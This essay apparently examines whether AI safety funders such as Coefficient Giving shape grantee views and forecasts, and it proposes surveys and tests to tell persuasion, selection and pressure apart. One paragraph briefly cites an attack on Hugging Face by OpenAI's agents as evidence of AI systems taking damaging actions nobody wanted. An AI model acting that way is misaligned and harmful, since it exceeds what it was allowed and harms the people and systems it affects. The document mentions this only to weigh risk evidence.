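Forecasters of AI progress agree with each other partly because they use the same measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind such forecasts. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single programme, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Sixteen sources appeared at least once, but the results were so unevenly spread that they amounted to only 1.85 equally represented sources. (To get this figure, Costa squared each source's share of the results, added the squares and divided 1 by the total.)

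Costa chose the sample to study computing power and capability, so the percentages may not hold for all AI evaluations. They also measure concentration rather than shared error. Still, as with the GBD, one flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results.

Even a single team can overestimate how independent its evidence is. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, also estimates when AI will program so well that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) now bases this estimate on METR's task lengths, how much AI speeds programmers up, and AI companies' revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was struck that all three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer.

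Revenue is useful because it measures something different. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods, partly by deferring to a co-author and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### No public funding bar

The effects of GiveWell's funding bar are much less likely to carry over. Coefficient's staff talk about a bar and have removed approval steps for grants "clearly above" it. But Coefficient appears to have published no multiple for AI safety, so a founder can't design a project to reach 6x, and a grantee can't find out that it has fallen from 8x to 5x.

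A funding bar will let through too many overrated projects even if it is private, as Haber argued GiveWell's does. Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who might notice an overrated project, since a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

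An explicit bar might give grantees more freedom. In Coefficient Giving's March letter, Berger argues that a funder that supports anything above its bar can stay fairly neutral about strategy, and warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". A malaria charity can read GiveWell's model and dispute its estimate of what a net costs, but an AI safety group has to guess what a grantmaker will find promising, which gives it more reason to echo what grantmakers have already written.

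### Forecasts that events can test

Critics have accused AI forecasters of choosing dates too distant for anyone to check. For timelines, fast progress has made that complaint out of date. Within six years of Cotra's 2020 report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) could identify the report's main mistake. The report implied that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to

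(10.7 / 3.6)^5 ≈ 230

so developers would end up with about 230 times as much effective compute as the report's growth rate implied.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate turned out to be about 200%. The report had disclosed that Cotra spent the least time on this input. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model, and its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. An outsider could therefore update the funder's model without the funder's permission, although Crox's figures came from Epoch, which the funder supports.

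The AI Futures Project grades its own forecasts more often. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The summer update put it at 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions and re-estimated others, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The forecasters choose the measures themselves, but they admit clear misses, such as expecting China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Their forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date is harder to count against them because they could attribute it to regulation or a deliberate pause.

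Forecasters' success in predicting AI timelines is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The participants with the best records on near-term questions, only some of which concerned AI, did not hold noticeably higher or lower estimates of existential risk than other participants.

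Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and another puts it at 0.4%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 99.6%, so the evidence will favour the second by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, it will be too late to use that evidence to revise grants.

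Some steps in Carlsmith's calculation are easier to test than its result. The first step is whether companies build AI that plans and acts, which anyone can observe. A later step is whether AI systems take damaging actions that nobody wanted, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence about that. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether humanity would permanently lose control.

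### Perhaps the funder was right early

Coefficient and its grantees may agree because it funded people who already shared its views. Few philanthropists took AI safety seriously when Open Philanthropy began funding it. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was an important reason the organisation ranked the cause so highly. A few other people had become worried after looking at the same trends, and Open Philanthropy funded some of them. In that case the grants made the field bigger without changing many minds, and the agreement isn't evidence that the funder pressured its grantees.

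This probably explains a lot. It also fits the fact that some people in the field expected powerful AI much sooner than Cotra did. Kokotajlo admired Cotra's model but changed its inputs, and by one account in the discussion with Yudkowsky, he had put even odds on powerful AI by about 2030 before ChatGPT appeared. Such disagreement is hard to explain if the funder imposed its numbers, because the field would then have repeated Cotra's date of about 2050.

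But seeing a problem early is only weak evidence that a grantmaker can also pick the research that will solve it. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI also thought that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money. People who defer in this way are sincere and would give the same answers anonymously, but their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence because they haven't checked the reasoning.

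### Practices from global health

GiveWell's critics could change an input in its open model and see how the result changed. Similarly, according to Mathers, WHO once gave countries linked spreadsheets filled with its estimates, and national researchers could replace any of them with local data to get an updated national study immediately. IHME's fuller disclosure under GATHER achieved less, because outsiders still lacked the data. Undocumented choices are also easy to miss. IHME left US deaths from prescription opioids out of its 2016 edition without disclosing it, then put them back in the next edition.

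Crox's work shows that open models already help with AI timelines. Coefficient could likewise publish the calculations behind the cost-effectiveness claims it makes to outside donors.

Paying critics had more modest results. GiveWell's contest produced Haber's argument, but red-teaming by GiveWell's own staff moved more money. A reader of Open Philanthropy's guidance suggested a bonus for the grantees who most changed the funder's mind. Open Philanthropy replied that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right. That is true, since a grantee could invent a disagreement to win one. But a bonus would at least give grantees a financial reason to criticize their funder when they expect criticism to hurt them.

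A funded rival is useful only if it collects its own data and each side can see the other's. The dispute about childhood pneumonia deaths stayed unresolved because IHME wouldn't share its data. A funder could make sharing a condition of both grants. In AI, a funder could pay a second group to set its own tasks for the models METR tests. Costa estimates that researchers would need roughly 23 to 31 models in common to detect a 10% distortion between two scales, but two versions of METR's own measure shared seven in the audit. Coefficient has instead given Epoch $68 million over three years, roughly tripling its capacity. That should produce better data, but it also makes the field more dependent on one supplier.

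Because analysts are separate from grantmakers, a health charity can dispute a GBD figure without arguing with its own funders. That separation didn't make IHME independent of its funder, which kept a say over senior hires. Coefficient moved towards the same separation when Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left, but in his letter Berger calls rebuilding an AI research team a potential priority for 2026. Such a team would probably improve Coefficient's grants. It could keep some distance from grantmakers by publishing without their approval and staying out of decisions about its critics.

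Long grants had mixed results in global health. Ten years of secure funding helped IHME grow, and it published results that were inconvenient for the Gates Foundation, but the funding didn't lead it to share its data. Coefficient's grants to Epoch and to Redwood, which is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, should make disagreeing with Coefficient less risky for now, though this protection presumably fades as renewal approaches.

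### Tests for persuasion, selection and pressure

Yudkowsky suspects a mixture of selection and "researchers knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but admits to having no estimate of how much each contributes. Nobody else seems to have one either. Three tests could provide it:

| Test | If persuasion | If selection | If pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record views before and after a first grant | Views move towards the funder's among people who study its reasoning, funded or not | Funded people agreed beforehand and barely change | Stated views move towards the funder's once money is at stake |
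| Compare anonymous and signed answers | Little difference | Little difference | More disagreement in anonymous answers |
| Watch what happens when the funder revises a forecast | People who find the reasons convincing change their plans, funded or not | Existing grantees carry on and new grants go to different people | Grantees close to renewal change most |

For the first test, researchers would have to start before anyone applied for money, because applicants may already be adjusting their answers. They could survey people entering training programmes such as MATS, then follow those who win grants, those who are turned down and those who never apply. If future grantees put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average, future rejected applicants put it at 10%, and neither average changes over two years, the gap is due to selection. If both groups start at 10% and only the grantees rise to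 20%, something about being funded changed their answers. Asking grantees for their reasons would help to show whether they were persuaded or were deferring to the funder.

The second test needs an outside organisation to run it. Since 2003, the Hewlett Foundation has regularly commissioned grantee surveys from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which keeps respondents anonymous. An AI safety version could randomly assign half the respondents to answer anonymously and tell the other half that Coefficient would see their names.

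The survey would have to be fairly large. If 30% of people disagreed with Coefficient's priorities anonymously and 20% did so under their own names, 200 respondents in each half would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 10-point difference. With 40 in each half, the margin would be about 19 points, too wide to show whether the difference was real. Colleagues tend to think alike, so the survey should cover many organisations rather than many people at a few.

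Researchers could also ask people to guess what their peers think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, AI research and policy experts guessed on average that their group's median answer to one question about timing was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. The paper suggests that social or professional pressure may discourage people from saying they expect digital minds soon, though people with such views may also have been more likely to respond.

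The third test would work best if Coefficient revised a forecast because its staff had found a mistake, rather than because of new AI progress, which everyone in the field sees at the same time. Redwood's money should last until about 2028 and Epoch's until about 2029, while other grantees will need renewals sooner. If only those other grantees changed their plans, pressure would be the most likely explanation, although large organisations can also be slow to change course. If people with no Coefficient money changed their plans just as much, persuasion or shared data would be a better explanation. The timing could help distinguish those two, because people who rely on METR's or Epoch's figures should start changing their plans when those figures change, even if Coefficient hasn't yet revised its forecast.
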